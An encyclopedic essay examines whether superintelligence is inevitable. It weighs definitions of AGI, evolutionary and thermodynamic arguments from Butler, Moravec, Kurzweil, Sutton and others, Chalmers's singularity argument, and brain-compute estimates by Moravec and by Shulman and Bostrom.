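# Is superintelligence inevitable? The arguments from evolution and technological momentum

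## What it means to call superintelligence inevitable

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. People have been predicting something like it since at least 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler remarked that machines were improving faster than humans, and some have called its arrival certain. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the first published claim of certainty to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. Vinge wrote in 1983 that a "technological singularity" was coming, a point at which progress becomes so fast that human life as we know it ends. He thought that nobody could yet predict how it would happen, and that this was not important.

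Company heads now make similar claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2021 of a technological future he called "unstoppable". In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same assumption in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival firm Anthropic. On Barkett's reading, both men present advanced AI as the next stage of human history, which leaves out the option of developing it more slowly or under other institutions. Two essays are a small sample, and a close reading can show how Altman and Amodei built their case but not whether anyone believed it.

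In passages like these, "inevitable" can mean at least four different things, and an argument that establishes one may not support the others. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" vary in meaning almost as much, so they come first.

### AGI and superintelligence

Most predictions of superintelligence include an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on which people and how wide a range. In OpenAI's charter, the range is most economically valuable work. A group led by Dan Hendrycks requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and on that scale scored the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 27% and 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists both definitions and six others.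 Language models drafted most of that review, for the RAND Corporation, and its human authors checked it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

The choice of definition matters. Four academics at the University of California San Diego argue in a Comment for *Nature*, which Erika Johnson wrote up for the university, that AGI has already arrived. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that producing it would require us to model. This disagreement is partly about minds and mathematics, and probably partly about vocabulary. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a single system can meet one definition and fail another, and in that case more test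 results will not settle the matter.

Forecast dates also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, the corresponding date was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap reflects the time between machines being able to do every job and the economy handing every job to them, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute some of it to how the survey framed the question. The survey is old by this field's standards and its dates are worth little now, but the gap between them still shows why a forecast of "AGI by such-and-such a year" needs to specify what would count as AGI.

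Definitions of superintelligence vary less. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in all their intellectual activities and would therefore be the last invention they needed to make. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about, a definition that he and Vincent Müller repeat in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, since a system could meet Bostrom's and still perform worse than a large research institute. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

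*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) compares the three terms and notes that the distinctions are useful but do not show that one stage inevitably leads to the next.

### Four claims in one word

In its weakest sense, "inevitable" means that superintelligence is physically possible. No law of nature forbids it, and it could exist given enough time. This is a claim about physics and perhaps about minds. It leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, since many possible machines will never exist because nobody wants them enough.

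A stronger claim is that someone will eventually build superintelligence if research continues. The most careful version is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom suggests that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He reasons that short-term priorities affect the order of discoveries more than which ones are eventually made, because a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

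Bostrom says this could be false in two ways. Some technology might be consistent with physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even while research in general continues. A permanent, effective ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so the "eventually" claim depends partly on human restraint. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. People could therefore know how to build a superintelligence and never switch one on.

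Another claim is that someone will build superintelligence within a stated number of years. This version matters to most governments and investors, and it is an ordinary forecast. It depends on guesses about money, talent, law and politics as well as the science. Even an excellent forecast doesn't make the outcome inevitable. For example, a government could still cancel a railway that was forecast, with good reason, to be finished by 2035.

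The last claim is that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone chooses, and it is the only one that removes choice. "Anyone" is best read as any single person, firm or government, because development would end if everyone stopped working on it. The claim therefore leaves open whether they could change the outcome by deciding together.

Technological determinism and technological momentum, two terms from the history of technology, are often confused. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a strong form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and that society has to adapt to it. Technological momentum is the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the inertia that a large technical system gains from the investment, skills and interests people have put into it. This inertia makes the system hard, but not impossible,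 to stop.

People switch between these claims without noticing. In *On Inevitability*, the programmer and essayist Fernando Borretti (2026) blames the word "inevitable", which covers the entire future of humanity, a period so long that almost anything will happen in it. A speaker can therefore start with a claim about the world a million years from now, which may well be true, and conclude that we should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that people have to state, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He thinks both of those claims are false, largely because so few companies can advance the technology.

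The number helps, but "superintelligence is 10-inevitable" could still be either a forecast or a claim that nobody can prevent it, and those need different evidence. People who build AI rarely make the bare inference that Borretti mocks. As he reports, they tend to say that superintelligence is coming soon in any case, so the right people had better build it first. That argument is better, but it assumes that superintelligence will arrive at about the same time whether or not the speaker takes part. Showing that it will arrive eventually doesn't support that assumption. If one developer's abstaining would delay superintelligence by fifty years, then taking part makes a very large difference to everyone alive now.

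### What "eventually" is worth

Superintelligence could be almost certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive in the next decade. Suppose, for illustration, that in every year in which nobody has yet built it, there is a 2% chance that someone will. The chance that someone builds it within n years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% over ten years and 87% over a hundred. Over a thousand years, it is virtually certain.

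Now let the yearly chance halve every decade: 2% a year for the first ten years, 1% for the next ten, then 0.5%, and so on forever. Research never quite stops, but it dries up. The chance that nobody ever succeeds is

0.98¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × … ≈ 0.67

so the total chance of superintelligence ever arriving is only about 33%. More than half of that falls in the first decade. After forty years the running total has already reached 31%, and the rest of time adds about two percentage points.

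In general, eventual success is certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit over all future years. A constant 2% chance meets this condition, but the halving series does not, because its yearly chances add up to just 0.4. Even a series that meets the condition can be useless for planning. If the chance in year t is 2% divided by t, so that it is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and two-thirds of a percent in the third, success is mathematically certain, but the chance of having succeeded takes roughly 600 trillion years to reach 50%.

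Real research does not follow any of these curves. The yearly chance could rise for a while as funding grows and earlier results make later ones easier, in which case a ten-year figure of 18% would be much too low. It could also fall because the easy ideas run out, investors lose patience, or governments intervene. If humanity dies out first, the chance drops to zero permanently, which is a problem for arguments that rely on the very long run. And if superintelligence is impossible, the chance was always zero, so someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that it is impossible cannot put the probability that it eventually arrives above 80%, however long research continues.

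### The premises a full argument needs

An argument that superintelligence will happen, not just that it is possible, needs three premises: that superintelligence can be built, that continued research will find out how, and that nobody able to stop the research will do so. Without the third, the argument supports only a conclusion like Bostrom's, which depends on research continuing.

Even then, the conclusion is only a prediction that nobody will stop the research. Several governments could be able to stop it and choose not to, in which case the outcome would be their decision and they would be responsible for it. To show that they have no choice, one would also have to show that a decision to stop would make no difference because somebody else would carry on.

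The usual arguments for inevitability support different premises, and few writers rely on just one. Appeals to evolution mostly support the premise that superintelligence can be built. Human brains are physical objects that arose without a designer, so matter can evidently be arranged to think, and there is no obvious reason why the human level should be the limit. In some evolutionary arguments, machines are also competitors that selection will favour over us, which bears on whether anybody could hold them back. Growth curves support the premise that research will find out how to build superintelligence, and most predicted dates for its arrival are based on them. But past progress depended on people's effort, so extending the curve assumes that they will keep it up.

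Arguments from the order of invention are based on the tendency of discoveries to come once their prerequisites are in place, often to several people at about the same time. This pattern again supports the premise that research will succeed. It also suggests that one inventor's refusal changes little, because another is close behind. Rivalry between firms and states supports the premise that nobody will stop, but it is not evidence that superintelligence can be built, since two countries can race to build a machine that neither will ever get to work.

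In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge based his argument on the steady acceleration of technology, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Fisher and Severini regard that combination as the pattern for most later arguments of this kind. They distinguish a strong version, which holds that a transformation of humanity is inevitable, from a weak one, which holds that it is likely. They say defenders of the strong version must be absolutely sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that we could recognise it, that the historical process will stay much as it has been, and that technology will keep improving exponentially.

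If each of the three premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. That would be more than enough to justify serious preparation, but people wouldn't ordinarily call an outcome with those odds inevitable.

The premise about stopping looks like the least secure of the three, and one of the leading developers treats it as an open question. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the things that could hold superintelligence back, and they allow that a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically or commercially infeasible even if it remained technically possible. But they also cite a mechanism that Allan Dafoe, one of their co-authors, described in 2015, in which economic and military competition favours groups that adopt powerful technologies, while groups that refuse them lose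 influence or disappear. They say only that this competition "might" override a slowdown, not that it must.

Unlike the other two premises, this one is such that believing it helps to make it true. Nobody's opinion affects whether a machine can think, but firms and governments decide whether to keep racing in light of what they expect of one another. A government convinced that its rivals will never stop has little reason to stop itself. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

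## Machines as the next stage of evolution

The oldest argument that machines will surpass us treats them as the next stage of evolution. It has four steps:

1. Evolution tends to produce greater intelligence over time.
2. Human culture and technology continue evolution by faster means.
3. Machines therefore improve much faster than human bodies and brains do.
4. So machines will eventually overtake us and take our place.

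On this view, the decisions of engineers and governments look like small parts of a process that began billions of years ago. The argument's defenders mostly agree about the middle two steps, but they disagree about what it would mean for machines to succeed us and whether we should welcome it.

### From Butler to Agüera y Arcas

Butler made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the world's largest steamship, and noted how slowly plants and animals had changed by comparison. He argued that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on organisms, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He also identified a vestigial organ, the small bump under the bowl of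 a tobacco pipe, which had been a broad, flat foot when smokers rested the hot bowl on the table.

Machines were also getting better at regulating themselves, which Butler thought would one day do for them what intellect had done for us. People would then live as horses and dogs do now, and probably live well, because the machines would still need us to feed, repair and reproduce them. He called this "simply a question of time", but urged his readers to destroy every machine at once. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved we were slaves already. The letter is at least partly a joke, and Butler reused the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Even so, its argument is incomplete, because the machines' supremacy was not certain if people could still destroy them. Butler also needed to show that people would not do so, and he offered no evidence for that.

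Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the argument seriously and welcomed the outcome. In *Mind Children* (1988), he starts from the fact that humans pass on a growing body of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Machines do more and more to maintain this culture, but they still need people. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, he argues, culture will be able to evolve without human biology, a change he calls a "genetic takeover". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, he describes intelligent machines as a near-term inevitability, "barring cataclysms", and advises us to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

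To show how fast machines are evolving, Moravec compared them with animals. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he matched industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. By the time of Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he thought some machines were approaching the lowest vertebrates. On this comparison, machines had made in about fifty years the progress that took animals more than 500 million, which makes technology about ten million times faster. He added that stopping this process became practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first farming civilisations began to compete. But he thought people could still steer it. He ends *Mind Children* by saying that we can, "if we choose", guide evolution, and he hoped for "tame" machines that would support us in a long retirement.

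Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects humans to merge with machines instead of being replaced by them. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a last one in which "the universe wakes up". He told Big Think that these epochs are stages in the evolution of information. He holds that this evolution inherently speeds up, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, and he supports the claim with growth curves. He looks forward to the result, and says on his website, Writings by Ray Kurzweil, that the world "will still be human".

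Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion but relies much less on biology. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued from four premises: nobody can speak for humanity or make it act as one, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power. He concluded that AI systems, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He sees this as a shift from living things that copy themselves without knowing how they work to intelligent beings that understand what they design and can change it. Sutton would like us to regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them, although he says we can choose whether to see them that way. Two of his premises concern politics and power, so the history of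 life offers little evidence for or against them.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, bases its argument on thermodynamics rather than natural selection. Its founders, who wrote under pseudonyms and included the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that matter with energy flowing through it tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into heat. Life does this better than rock, and a growing, intelligent civilisation does it better still, so they concluded that the universe is biased towards more intelligence on ever larger scales. They profess no particular loyalty to biological intelligence. They call the process unstoppable but also want people to speed it up.

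The physics supports much less than this. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum cost for self-replication. If a replicator copies itself at rate g and falls back into its ingredients at rate δ, each copy must increase the total entropy of the replicator and its surroundings, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, by at least a fixed amount:

ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Something that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart therefore usually has to give off more heat. The formula describes a physical requirement for replication, but it doesn't imply that replicators will become more intelligent. England later suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy may, under some conditions, drift towards arrangements that absorb that energy well. Even if he is right, a system can absorb and release energy without intelligence. For example, a forest fire can turn a large amount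 of stored energy into heat in an afternoon.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also starts from evolution but doesn't expect machines to replace us. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he classes AI as a "major evolutionary transition", a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, things that used to replicate separately combine and replicate as a unit, the parts divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight cases in 1995, including the origin of complex cells from simpler ones. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industrialisation, and sees AI as a further partnership between people and machines. He also points out that older forms usually survive, as bacteria did after complex cells appeared and solitary insects did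 after social ones appeared.

That is only partly reassuring, because bacteria survived as a group while countless species died out, and humans are a single species. It's also unclear whether AI meets the first condition, since people can still reproduce without it. He could reply that city-dwellers already depend on machines to stay alive. He regards that dependence as a danger, and warns that one nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of the country's electronics and cause mass death. He therefore welcomes the transition with caution. He thinks it is already under way, and he sees no point in waiting for a threshold called superintelligence, because in his view humanity is already collectively superintelligent.

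### Does evolution tend towards intelligence?

Three billion years ago the only living things were microbes, and now there are people, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no upward drive is needed to explain this change. In *Full House* (1996) he described a drunk who leaves a bar and staggers at random between the bar's wall and a gutter. The drunk cannot pass through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter without aiming for it. Similarly, life began near the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, so it had almost no room to become simpler, and random change could only spread it toward greater complexity.

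A simple model shows how far lineages can rise by chance alone. A million lineages start at a floor and repeatedly move one step up or down at random, staying put whenever a move would take them below it. After 10,000 moves, the average lineage is about 80 steps up and the highest is nearly 500, even though a lineage above the floor was always as likely to fall as to rise. More lineages are still at the floor than at any other height. Gould thought that life looks much like this, with bacteria the most common kind of organism throughout its history and complex animals a thin tail.

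Gould could also cite measurements by the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of mammals with those of their fossil ancestors. If selection generally favoured complexity, descendants would usually be more complex than their ancestors, but McShea found no consistent tendency of that kind. Backbones are weak evidence about brains, and Gould could accept that selection favoured bigger brains in particular groups, including ours, while denying that it favoured complexity in general. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he added that chance had largely decided which lineages survived, and he doubted that anything like human intelligence would appear if we could replay the history of life from the early Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago.

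Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on Cambrian fossils Gould had celebrated in that book, came to the opposite view. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in distantly related lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Crows and apes both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and probably couldn't do anything similar. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris concluded that evolution has a limited number of workable solutions and repeatedly arrives at the same ones, so something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life had begun. He was much less confident that life would begin at all, and thought we might be alone in the universe.

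Convergence is good evidence that not everything in evolution is a fluke, but it is weaker support for the first step. Crows and apes both inherited a brain from that common ancestor, so they are not fully independent trials. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, but the kind of intelligence that can accumulate science and build computers has, as far as we know, evolved once. Even if Conway Morris is right, his conclusion is about animals under natural selection, and it applies to machines only if technology is a continuation of evolution.

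### What technology shares with evolution

Technology does resemble living things in that designs vary, people copy the successful ones, and later designs build on earlier ones and carry traces of them, as Butler's pipe did. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick extends the idea to the rest of the universe, suggesting that cultural evolution elsewhere may already have produced non-biological intelligence.

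But engineers can look ahead. Natural selection cannot favour a harmful mutation because it will be useful later, whereas a company can lose money for ten years on a design it expects to work in the eleventh. Moravec acknowledges this in *Mind Children*, where he says evolution is blind and humans have acquired "partial sight". Inventors can also combine unrelated technologies. Animal lineages mostly stay separate once they have split, so a bat cannot acquire feathers from a bird, but a smartphone combines a telephone, a camera, a radio and a computer. The contrast isn't absolute, because bacteria often swap genes across lineages. Finally, people select machines on purpose. Butler noticed this as well, and thought human selection was quicker than natural selection but more prone to mistakes.

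These differences support the third step of the argument and weaken the fourth. Foresight, borrowing and deliberate selection are a large part of why a technology can change more in ten years than a mammal does in a million, but all three depend on people deciding what to fund, copy and keep. Breeding would be a closer biological comparison. Breeders produced most modern kinds of dog within about two centuries, far faster than natural selection would have, and they could have stopped at any time or bred for something else.

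Moravec answers that machines will eventually maintain, copy and design themselves, and that human selection will then stop mattering. Some theorists doubt that culture can ever break away from genes. On Memetics, a personal blog, quotes a version of their argument, which says that if culture started to harm people's genetic fitness, natural selection would favour people who were choosier about what they learned, and this keeps culture "on a leash". The blogger objects that one system of inheritance can take over from another. He is probably right about machines, since the leash works by changing human learners over many generations, and self-copying machines would not need human learners. But engineers would first have to build such machines. It is circular to argue that machine evolution will make engineers build them, because machines can evolve on their own only after that. Moravec actually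 expects them to be built because companies and countries compete, which is a different argument from machine evolution.

### Is intelligence a ladder?

Talk of a "next stage" also suggests a single scale of intelligence, with animals below us and machines about to pass us. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against this idea in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He writes that every species alive today comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a human. He also thinks intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed us in many ways but doubts that any one of them will do everything better, because every design involves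 trade-offs.

The history of computing supports Kelly on one point. Moravec described machines as retracing the path of animal evolution, but they have not done so in order. Computers played strong chess long before robots could cross a cluttered room quickly and reliably, and Moravec remarked in 1988 that it is easier to make machines match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Kelly's claim that nobody had evidence of exponential improvement in AI's performance predates large language models and is of little use now.

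Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more precise. On their definition, a system is more generally intelligent if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. Reducing this to one number requires sorting the goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts, and equally plausible ways of doing so could give the same system very different scores. They call AI a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and prone to errors that few people would make, and they expect it to stay that way because its architecture is so unlike ours. They consider a system with superhuman strengths and odd gaps much likelier than a general superintelligence. They also warn sceptics that an absurd mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence, since humans have it and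 still fall for optical illusions.

One can accept most of this objection and still expect superintelligence. The weights given to different abilities matter only when each of two systems is better at something. A system that is better at everything ranks higher under any weighting. Bostrom defines superintelligence as something close to that, with a large advantage in nearly every field people care about. The objection is therefore stronger against graphs with "intelligence" on the vertical axis than against the idea of superintelligence itself, and a lot depends on whether the gaps in machines' abilities will close.

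The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have disagreed about this for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that when the two argued about GPT-3 in 2022, Pinker was more impressed by its blunders and Alexander by its abilities. In an open letter in September 2026, Pinker objected that predictions of disaster treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals, through dull and clever humans, to AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, though, that he admits he underestimated language models.

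In his reply, Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument needs nothing deeper. He also offers evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists call the general factor, or g, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, he reports, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. He expects that even if models' abilities are uneven, models that keep improving will eventually surpass people at the things the models do worst. He also cites a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that "proved" machines can never be larger than people. Size has many dimensions, and a snake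 can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet everyone agrees that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

The spoof is a fair answer to Kelly, who calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it only compares AI models with one another. They differ largely in how much computing power and data their developers used, so it isn't surprising that their abilities rise together. All of them could still share weaknesses that comparing them would not reveal. Alexander's argument from continued improvement is better, but it depends on where the limit is. He grants that progress will eventually level off and says that nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit just below human level. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is above human level for every ability. His case also rests on the record of language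 models, so it would be just as strong if technology had nothing to do with evolution.

### From trend to necessity, and from "will" to "should"

Even if intelligence has been increasing for hundreds of millions of years, first in animals and now in machines, that would only be a trend. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that people often mistake trends for laws. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it do. Dinosaurs dominated the land for more than 100 million years, until an asteroid struck. Moravec concedes this point with the phrase "barring cataclysms", but losing funding, electricity or government permission could also interrupt machine progress. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) accuses the AI industry of profiting from the same confusion by telling a story in which technical advance is "tantamount to an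 inevitable law of nature".

Whether machines will succeed us and whether we should want them to are separate questions. Butler and Moravec made similar predictions, but Butler called for war on the machines while Moravec proposed a comfortable retirement for humans. Moravec explained his preference in the 1998 interview, saying that he found the evolution of life "the most interesting thing around" and that people who chose to stagnate would be tragic failures by his standards. Someone who cares more about the people alive now could accept all his facts and still reject his advice. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also separates these questions. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", yet he asked the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and said that we should not be okay with a "handover"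 of society to AI.

Evolution is a poor moral guide in any case. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that ethical progress means resisting the struggle for existence, because those who survive it need not be morally the best. Natural selection favors whatever reproduces successfully, including parasites such as tapeworms. Sutton's comparison with children has a similar weakness, since parents' pride usually depends on how their children turn out.

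Effective accelerationists have the most trouble here, because they ask people to support a physical tendency. The second law of thermodynamics will hold whether governments subsidise data centres or ban them, so it can't be a reason to do either. Nobody needs to promote a process that nothing can stop. If people can speed it up, they can presumably slow it down too, so they have to ask what it would produce and who would benefit.

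## Human evolution as proof that intelligence can be built

Another evolutionary argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on any trend or law of progress. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. In 1976, Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects were evidence that flying machines were possible long before anybody built one.

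### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its most careful form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
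2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++, again within decades.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument, meaning roughly that nothing gets in the way. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

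Evolution supports only the first premise. Chalmers reasons that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can probably do the same before long. He specifies that this happened "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so critics must say whether they think evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck. His second argument for the premise is that the brain is a machine and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Both arguments could fail if something non-physical affects how the brain works and engineers cannot reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but doesn't consider the matter settled.

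For the second premise, he argues that engineers will probably reach human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible. Human reproduction isn't, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation isn't either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

The third premise relies on I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than us at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. Chalmers points out that this requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep increasing but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

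In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants human-level AI for the sake of argument but disputes this step, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers had defended the step by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. One exceptional person is weak evidence for a rule that has to hold over many generations of machines. Evolution doesn't support the step either, because as far as we know it has never produced anything more intelligent than humans.

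"Defeaters" are whatever prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives, since people might not want to build AI, or might use laws, money or military force to stop others from building it. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, although he says it is far from obvious that there will be any, or that prevention could work indefinitely.

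Chalmers's conclusion therefore depends on nobody stopping AI development. The philosopher Prinz (2013) notes that the argument makes AI++ likely but "not quite inevitable". If Chalmers is right, people will be able to build superintelligence within a few centuries, but they could still decide not to.

### How much computing a brain needs

Centuries is a wide margin, and Moravec tried to narrow it by estimating how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina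 would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on how "larger" is measured. Moravec compared volumes, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would reduce the answer to 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his published estimates started at 10¹² in the 1970s, reached 10¹³ in the 1980s by a different method, and settled at 10¹⁴ after he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be bigger than those in the retina.

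Moravec also tried to check his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips performed the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he gave no independent reason to choose that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

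Moravec predicted that computers of this power would cost about $1,000 before 2030, and he was close. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card at about $2,000 that can do roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. But his estimate leaves out the program that a human-level mind would also need. Programmers already knew how to detect edges, but they did not know what most of the brain computes, let alone how to write code for it.

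Moravec expected the programs to follow the hardware. He blamed much of AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on researchers' computers, which stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout. He also expected future programs to learn most of their content on much larger machines, after which engineers would copy the results into robots. This fairly describes how developers now train AI systems, but it means that 10¹⁴ is at best the computing power needed to run a mind, and producing one could take vastly more. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that researchers lacked the necessary theory.

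### The price of re-running evolution

Even if nobody knows how to write an intelligent program, computers could in principle search for one as evolution did, by varying many candidates and keeping the best. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computation this would take. They count only the roughly one billion years of evolution since nervous systems appeared, because engineers can use mains electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

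Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which they say dominate the mass of animals on land. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. The total is 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so it would need 10³⁴ times the power required for one neuron. The total depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

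| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the whole computer | Years to get there from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, covering groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 121–127 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 141 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 161 |
| Realistic, with many parts per neuron | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 181–188 |

The last column starts from the fastest supercomputer of the time, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and uses the paper's rate of a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years.

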